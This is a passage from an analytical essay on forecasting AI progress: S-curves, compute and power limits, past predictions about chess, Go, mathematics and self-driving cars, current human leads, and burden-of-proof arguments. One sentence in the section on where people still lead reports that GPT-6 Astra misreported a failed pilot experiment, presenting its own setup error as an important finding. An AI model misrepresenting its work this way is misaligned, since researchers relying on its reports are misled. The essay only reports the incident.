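METR had already published a result above the implied ceiling in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed about two weeks after the paper. Even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and its central estimate is at least three times the ceiling.

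Alexander puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people saw too early. That is a little unfair, because Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued growth plausible. Their own curve turned out to illustrate that fragility. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. When all the data come from the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

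A better test is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one best predicts the hidden points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This is evidence against a slowdown in the years the data cover, but no test on past data can rule out a slowdown next year.

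### One S-curve after another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which ability is the product of two technologies:

h = γ<sub>1</sub> × b × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × r)

In this equation, b is the strength of the base model, r is the strength of its reasoning, and the γs set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow their own logistic curves. Base models improved quickly and then slowed, while reasoning arrived in late 2024 and kept the total rising. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then drops below it, so the results for Opus 4.6 didn't refute it.

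Airspeed records show how a series of S-curves can look like a single exponential. Propellers reached their limit, then jets took over and reached theirs. Suppose each new technology multiplies performance by ten over three years and then stops improving. If the next one always starts as soon as the last one stops, performance doubles about every 11 months for as long as new technologies keep coming. If each one starts five years after the last one stops, the average doubling time is about 29 months, and progress looks like it has reached a plateau during each wait. The forecasting bots on Metaculus looked stuck for four rounds before most of their gap to the professionals disappeared.

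Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a fixed number of technologies. When k evenly spaced technologies are multiplied together, performance at first grows like e<sup>kx</sup>, where x is time. Each technology that levels off lowers the coefficient of x by about one, so growth slows step by step until it stops. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies keep arriving. The theorem doesn't cover whether they will, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

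It is hard to know when one of the S-curves is over. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That was consistent with the base technology having reached its limit. But the loss then began to fall again, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since early 2026 it had been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025.

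The test text is only a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way progress was measured produced the shape of the curve. But if the change is real, the base models' progress had only paused, and someone who declared it over in 2025 would have been wrong despite having three years of flat data as evidence.

### The inputs behind the curve

AI progress needs money, chips, electricity, data and better methods. We can ask how fast each is growing and how long that growth can last, which we can't learn from a fitted curve.

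The clearest limit is money. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, for Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would pass $10 trillion a year in 2030, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output, and exceed all of that output two years later. So this growth rate has to fall within a few years, whatever happens to the technology.

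Computing power can keep growing even when spending on it grows more slowly. Chips do more work per dollar over time, and a company that spends the same amount every year still adds to its stock of chips.

Chips also need power. If computing grows fourfold a year and each year's chips do 50% more computing with the same electricity, power use grows about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a company that draws one gigawatt today would need about 135 gigawatts in five years, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a shortage of electricity could slow the growth of computing before a shortage of money does.

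The computation used for a single model is harder to estimate. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure, including many of the newest. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still have used more, because Kaplan wrote only "most".

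Kaplan attributes most of the growth in AI's ability in recent years to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a model that would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations needs only about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> a year later. This weakens any prediction that AI progress will stop when the chips run out. Progress still depends on chips, though, because researchers need them to test ideas, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

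Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this dependence:

software progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing)<sup>0.45</sup>

Labor here includes work done by AI. If labor grows tenfold and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5. The formula puts no limit on this speedup, since enough labor can always make up for a lack of chips. In reality, extra researchers, human or machine, may eventually have nothing to do but wait for experiments to finish.

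There was no sign of that point at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's research and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

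METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is under half once we count the extra computing that Anthropic bought for its researchers. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed shows computing was not already a tight bottleneck, but that it could still become one later.

The inputs also depend on one another. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in large ones. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would also lose some of the gains from new methods. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

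Data is the input with the least clear limit. The stock of human writing grows much more slowly than computing power, so developers also generate data, for example by having models attempt problems and keeping the attempts that pass a check. Alexander notes that nobody knows how long such methods will keep working.

Knowing what causes growth allows more specific predictions, though these can still be wrong. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent tenfold growth came partly from a one-time catch-up. Developers used to devote very little of their computing to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so they could increase that share very quickly. A share that rises from 1% to 50% has grown 50-fold, but it can at most double again. After that, the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing. The post therefore predicts a slower pace in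 2026 or 2027. METR's November results were still exponential on tasks that a program can check, so there was no clear sign of a slowdown by then.

### Signs that an input is running out

For each input, different evidence would show that it was becoming scarce:

| Input | Evidence of scarcity |
|---|---|
| Money | Spending outgrows revenue until investors refuse to cover the difference |
| Chips | The price of a given amount of computing rises, and buyers wait longer for deliveries |
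| Power | Finished data centers stand idle because they have no electricity |
| Data | Predictions of unseen text stop improving when developers add computing, unless they also find new data |
| Methods | Each further gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last |

A shortage of one input wouldn't be enough to show that progress has stopped, because developers can replace one input with another. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because reinforcement learning had improved. Strong evidence of a plateau would be a shortage of some input together with slower growth on a test where higher scores were still possible. Even then, if more power stations or a new method could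 end the plateau, it would be a delay rather than a limit.

A shortage can also affect one skill and not another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, who argued earlier that hard problems would hold machines back, says that METR's graph is a poor guide to real work. He compares extrapolations of the graph with AI companies' own data on how AI performs in their research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about 20 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay much longer.

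In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though in a year the rating of the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above". Feedback on whether the work is any good is scarce for a skill like this. More chips and electricity don't directly supply that feedback, and a growth curve based on programming tasks gives little idea of when machines will have enough of it.

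## The record of past claims about human and machine limits

A growth curve for one skill is little help in predicting another, so many people rely on history instead. Experts once doubted that machines could play strong chess, master Go or prove important theorems, and machines now do all three. Some people infer from these cases that today's human leads will end too. Those who expect some leads to last point to machines that experts promised by a certain date but that arrived decades late or haven't arrived yet.

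### Chess

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who stressed tacit knowledge, made his first well-known attack on AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that strong players first notice that part of the board looks promising and then calculate moves, while programs could only calculate. He doubted that anyone could program the first step.

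Two years later Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, a program from MIT. He replied that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting what later ones would do. That is a fair defense of his remark about amateurs. He may also have been right about how people play, but he was wrong to think that a machine had to play the same way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second and did nothing much like noticing a promising area.

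In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet two AI researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie, £500 that no program would beat him in a chess match within ten years. Others joined the bet, and the stakes rose to £1,250. Levy won in 1978 by beating the leading program, Chess 4.7, although he lost one game and drew another. He had predicted only a delay, and in 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0.

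Garry Kasparov, then world champion, made less careful predictions. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), by Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, recounts that a reporter asked Kasparov in 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000. "No way," he said. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. He won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, by 4–2, and lost the second in 1997, by 3½–2½. Like Dreyfus, he had misjudged the skill. He knew how much intuition his own play needed, but he could not infer from that what a machine would need.

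Chess programs didn't take a clear lead over humans straight away. Vladimir Kramnik, the next champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003. The question seemed settled only in 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Someone applying Alexander's two-year test for forecasting bots to the drawn matches might have concluded that chess programs had stopped at the human level.

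In chess, people working with computers kept a lead over computers alone for longer than unaided people did. Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer, and played the first such match in 1998. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. Human–machine teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs using three ordinary computers at once. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

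Writers on the future of work cited this result for years as proof that people would always add something. The advantage faded as programs improved, although nobody ran a test decisive enough to show when it ended. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw. Once a program rarely makes mistakes serious enough to lose a game, a person correcting them has little to contribute.

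### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, skeptics turned to Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years.

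People closer to the work also expected progress to take longer than it did. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, told Wired that machines might need another ten years to beat a top player, though he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, although Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 himself.

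Hut was right that searching every line of play was hopeless. AlphaGo instead studied human games and played against itself to learn which moves were worth examining. The size of the game was a sound argument against the method that had won at chess, but not against machines in general.

Go programs still had a weakness after they surpassed human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to search for positions that another Go program, KataGo, misplayed. It found that KataGo often failed to detect danger to a group of stones that formed a loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. Go programs were far better than people in ordinary games but less reliable against an opponent who knew their weaknesses.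 Pelrine's wins depended on a flaw in one design, though, and he needed a machine to find it.

### Mathematics

Forecasters also underestimated machines at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Superforecasters in a tournament that year put it at 2.3%. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected the programs to get so good so quickly.

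Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so mathematicians could still reasonably doubt that AI would be good at research. A group of them set up First Proof to test this. Mathematicians submit problems from their own work that they have solved but not published (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, and about thirty experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

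Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system in June solved six or seven of ten math problems, depending on how strictly one counted small errors. By October the best system, ProofCouncil, had solved nine of a new set of ten, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil has several models work on each problem and check one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, at a cost of $36 for the whole set, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

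People had solved all ten problems, so by the strict definition the result was not superhuman. But each human solution came from a specialist working on a question of their own choosing. The machines worked on topics from topology to statistics with 24 hours and no human help, and probably no individual mathematician could have matched nine out of ten under those conditions. The test was limited to problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Reviewers thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately and that the explanations were generally weak.

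Open problems are a better test of whether machines have passed people, because no person has solved them. On October 6 OpenAI published results on 372 of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer, who recognized one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, wrote "I am stunned." Tim Santens said in the same collection that he had thought another of the results was "complete science fiction". On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

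*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) opens with that proof and attempts to measure the whole wave of such results. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although some people had thought they were AI's specialty.

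An older estimate gives a sense of scale. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone posed them. At that rate, the number of solutions to expect from 100 open problems in six months is

100 × (1 − 2<sup>−0.5/100</sup>) ≈ 0.35

The actual number was about ninety times higher. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own list, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large.

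### Forecasts that were too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

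All four predictions failed. Chess took 39 years instead of ten. When a machine first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, but nothing a machine found on its own before the 2020s came close to the results of 2026. Simon and Newell's early programs had proved theorems from a logic textbook using rules of thumb that seemed to resemble human reasoning, and the two men wrongly expected the same approach to extend to much harder problems.

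In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that machines would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. By 2021 programs could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but no program could read the full range of scans as well as a radiologist.

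John Zech and colleagues (2018) found part of the reason when they tested a pneumonia detector at different hospitals. Given one random scan with pneumonia and one without, the program scored the one with pneumonia higher 93% of the time when the scans came from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 82% of the time when they came from another hospital. It had partly learned to recognize the hospital, which is a good clue to how common pneumonia is among its patients. So Hinton was roughly right about how skilled programs would become on a fixed set of images, but wrong about how reliable they would be when the images changed.

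Hinton also misjudged adoption. Radiologists talk to other doctors, plan scans and supervise procedures, and hospitals and insurers are slow to let a program take responsibility for a diagnosis. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

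Self-driving cars are a clearer case of misjudged reliability. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Test cars could already handle most ordinary driving, but people rarely cause fatal crashes, so a car that usually drives well may still be far more dangerous than a person.

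Even proving that a car is safe enough takes a long time. Americans have roughly 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a car had the same rate r, its chance of driving N miles without one would be about e<sup>−rN</sup>. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND set that chance at 5% and solve for N:

N = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

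A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance without a death.

The cars did eventually become reliable in some places. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Brin's date was three years too early for Phoenix and many more for most of the world. Adoption explains part of the remaining delay, because a company needs permits, maps, depots and customers in each new city.

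### What AI researchers expected

A survey is a fairer record of expert opinion than a selection of quotations, which can be picked to make experts look foolish, because it fixes the tasks and collects many forecasts before anyone knows the results. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. They asked when a leading lab could build a machine to do each task, whether or not any lab chose to, which separates skill from adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports the answers of 352 people.

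Here are the dates by which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of success, for seven of the tasks:

| Task | Date with a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People were still ahead |
| Win the World Series of Poker | about 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Robots were still far slower |
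| Write simple programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Machines could prove them by 2026, but people still chose most of them |

In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best human score was 90. The model used far more computing than a normal chatbot does, but the survey didn't rule that out.

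If forecasters give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, it should arrive earlier about half the time, so a single early arrival doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The pattern across skills is more informative. Researchers' forecasts for writing, programming and mathematics were too late, and the error was larger for forecasts further ahead, from about three years for simple programs to 25 for the Putnam mathematics competition. Their forecast for laundry folding was too early. AI usually masters games before other skills, but *Angry Birds* is an exception, perhaps because few strong teams worked on it.

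The surveys also show how unreliable such forecasts are. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a similar question, about automating every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and put the date for every task at 2047, down from 2060 in a survey one year earlier. Events in that year could justify a 13-year change only if the earlier estimate had been very uncertain or wrong.

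### Where people still lead

In late 2026, humans lead most clearly in work whose results can't be checked quickly. Since October, Epoch AI has published tests of models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. A score of 100% means the output meets every requirement an employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% and did worst on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

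Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all the work behind the 65% score, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the job was done. But they had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it in one try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and two models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, but none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task.

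People also lead by a wide margin in freelance work, although the margin is shrinking. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent in July succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

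AI now surpasses humans at some research skills but not others. On *TasteVal*, which measures skill at designing AI experiments, the best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much. Judging someone else's research plan seems to be harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance.

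*TasteVal* scores the results of experiments, while *TASTE* measures agreement with human opinion, because nobody carried out its proposals. *TasteVal*'s tasks also come with a fast, accurate measure of progress. When the researchers hid that measure on four tasks, the advantage of an earlier Claude model fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

The human lead on *TASTE* also partly reflects how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 77% after discussion, once Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held verdicts and pairs whose scores were far apart. That is a sensible way to find questions with a right answer, but it leaves out proposals on which people would have done badly. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that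 the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and that the best model used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of well-known papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which were which. They mostly preferred the designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's but thought his questions were more valuable. However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to beat him on that measure.

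The human experts on *TasteVal* showed no lead over the models in new ideas. The researchers found no component that was truly new to the literature in the experts' solutions or in 540 of the models' chosen solutions. At most, this shows that doing well in 40 hours of computing did not require a new invention. People did have an advantage in judging whether an improvement was significant. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while the models they were compared with rarely repeated an experiment.

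### What the fallen leads can prove

The famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember them because the human lead ended. If a fifth of all human leads were permanent, a list of ended leads would include none of them and would look the same as if every lead were temporary. *Angry Birds* and laundry folding missed their predicted dates, but they are rarely listed with chess and Go.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate survival from a study in which many patients are still alive. They can't just average the lifetimes of those who have died. AI Impacts used one of their methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, to allow for conjectures that were still open. But this method can't be used to distinguish a human lead that will last forever from one that will last another century, because both still hold when the data end.

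A partial remedy is to use lists that somebody drew up for other reasons, and to count the failures as well:

| List | How many machines could do |
|---|---|
| First Proof's ten research problems, October 2026 | 9 for the best system, 10 for all systems together |
| The 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics | 32 resolved in six months, during the wave of AI results |
| About 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model | 372 at least partly, about 235 completely |
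| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | 15.8% for the best agent |
| Tasks from Epoch AI's own work, November 2026 | None to an employee's standard |

The OpenAI figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model completely solved about 6% of the problems it received. That is astonishing for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but anyone who saw only the 372 results would not know about the other 94%.

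The lists also show the second flaw, that machines master easily measured tasks first. Games and formal proofs give developers exact feedback, which speeds up progress and makes success easy to notice. Chess, Go and olympiad problems are therefore unusual, and success at them is weaker evidence about planning research or designing a clear graphic. Even within mathematics, machines improved much faster at finding proofs than at explaining them to a reader. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (early 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt expected this kind of unevenness to last.

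The third flaw is that the old claims rested on different reasons, and some weren't claims about permanence. Levy predicted that he would be safe for ten years and was safe for 21. Hut named a date, though a distant one. Kasparov did say "never", because he thought strong play required human intuition. That reason has a bad record, as does the related one that a task has too many possibilities to search. Anyone who uses either today should explain why it will work better than it did for chess and Go. Kasparov's defeat has little bearing on a different argument, such as that peacemaking gives a learner too few results to learn from.

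Scoring forecasts by who turned out right also favors the optimists, because "machines will never do this" can only be proven wrong, while "machines will do this one day" can only be proven right. Simon and Newell look better every decade, although their forecast was wrong by a factor of four. A fair score has to compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. Optimists' dates were much too early for chess in 1958 and for self-driving cars in the 2010s, and skeptics' dates were much too late for Go and mathematics. Because the errors run in both directions, we can't apply a single correction to the next forecast.

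Something does survive all this for mental skills with a cheap and exact test. Suppose each human lead of this kind has the same unknown chance of ending within a few decades, and that we start with no idea what the chance is. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then says that after n leads have all ended, the chance that the next one will end is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Chess, Go, poker and olympiad mathematics are four cases of AI surpassing humans, so the rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that it will do so at another skill. But the cases aren't independent, because all four relied on the same mixture of search, learning and faster chips. Counting them as one case lowers the probability to 2/3. Humans also lead at some skills missing from this famous list, such as playing *Angry Birds*, which is a reason to stay below the top of that range. About three in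 four is a reasonable starting estimate, before anyone considers the particular skill or the reasons for thinking it special.

For skills that only human judgment can score, the record has too few finished cases to support a numerical estimate. Machines have surpassed professional translators in some language pairs, and graduates of writing programs at short imitations of famous authors. The gap between humans and machines has narrowed within a year on the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tasks. These results are signs that human leads in such skills can shrink, but the four machine victories at games and olympiad problems add little further evidence.

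## Who bears the burden of proof

Nobody can yet prove that machines will overtake the best human negotiators, or that they won't. In such disputes, each side tends to say that the burden of proof is on the other. The phrase comes from law, where the side with the burden loses if neither side proves its case. In arguments about AI, it can mean who has to give reasons next, how much evidence a person needs before believing a claim, or what to do while the evidence is missing.

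### Speaking, believing and acting

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, by the philosopher Aijaz and colleagues, distinguishes a duty to provide reasons from a duty to have them. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody expects you to produce the evidence, but someone who denies it has to explain why. You still need good reasons for your belief, but you don't have to state them, because repeating what is already settled wastes time. The duty to provide reasons can pass back and forth as each side offers something new. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, also treats the burden as part of a dialogue, where it sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other.

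By contrast, Aijaz and colleagues argue that the duty to have evidence falls equally on both sides when truth is the only aim. Someone who gives a 70% chance that machines will overtake human negotiators also gives a 30% chance that they won't, and evidence that raises one number lowers the other by the same amount. So saying that only the other side has to prove its case is no reason to believe that humans will keep their lead or that they will lose it.

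Deciding how to act differs from deciding what to believe, because one mistake can do more harm than another. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a man who has come to clean the gutters and doesn't know whether the ladder is safe. Even if he doesn't believe the ladder is unsafe, he should stay on the ground unless he has good evidence that it is safe, since a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters.

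*The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, argues that courts need a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt" because they have to reach a decision. People in a discussion often want to know only how much more or less to believe something, and then it may not matter whether their belief crosses any threshold.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues that ordinary disputes can have the same structure as trials. In an example it takes from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, A wants M to invest in a property and B opposes it. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money, so A bears what Wigmore calls the risk of nonpersuasion.

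Both views can be right about AI. There is no default answer to how likely machines are to overtake negotiators. But a foreign ministry may keep training negotiators as before unless somebody convinces it to stop, and in that case anyone who wants a change bears what Wigmore called the risk of non-persuasion. This burden comes from the ministry's habits and is not evidence about what machines can do.

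### The case against "never"

The philosopher William Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible owes an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. Aijaz and colleagues think this is plausible as a rule about who should speak next but very controversial as a rule about what to believe. Either way, someone who says that no machine will ever negotiate better than people needs to give an argument.

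An argument that AI will never surpass humans at some skill has to cover every future design, including those nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith accept this about their claim that no machine will achieve general intelligence. They call the claim "modal and universal" and acknowledge that the flaws they describe in benchmarks can't prove it. A single machine that achieved general intelligence would disprove it. A narrower claim, such as that systems trained only on human text will stay behind, is easier to defend but gives people less protection.

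It would also be a coincidence if the ceiling for all agents lay exactly at the level of the best person alive. A barrier that stops only machines would be less of a coincidence, because it could lie anywhere between the machines' current level and that of the best person, but that range narrows as machines improve. To preserve the human lead in Icelandic translation, the barrier would have to stop machines within the ten points that separated them from the human translator in 2025.

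Some theories offer a mechanism that would stop machines near the human level, though they may be wrong. For example, a system that could only imitate people would inherit their limits, and chance might limit human and machine forecasters to the same accuracy.

In his Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves, Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some particular alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks whether it includes obvious factors such as data-center growth and better algorithms, and why it differs from existing forecasts. If they have no model, he asks why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

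It is fair to ask for a model, but anyone who says that AI *will* reach the alarming level owes us one as well.

### The case against "eventually"

"AI will surpass humans at negotiation" is also a positive claim, and people can build it into a question without defending it. In Walton's example from parliament, a member asks why the government is making such savage cuts, and a minister answers that it is proceeding as humanely as it can. By answering this way, the minister concedes that the cuts are savage. Similarly, anyone who answers "When will AI overtake diplomats?" with "not for fifty years" has granted that AI will eventually do so.

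Van Rooij and colleagues, who claimed to have proved that human-like AI is intractable, also point out that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable. Guerzhoy, who found the gap in their proof, agrees that nobody has, and says he hasn't proved the opposite of their claim either.

A claim of machine superiority also has to specify which people and tasks it covers. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence require performance that matches or exceeds people's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers their decisive weakness to be that they leave "human" unspecified, so success can depend on quietly choosing a favorable comparison group. Often the party making the claim chooses the tasks too. That is a good reason to ask for details before accepting the result, though it doesn't make the result false.

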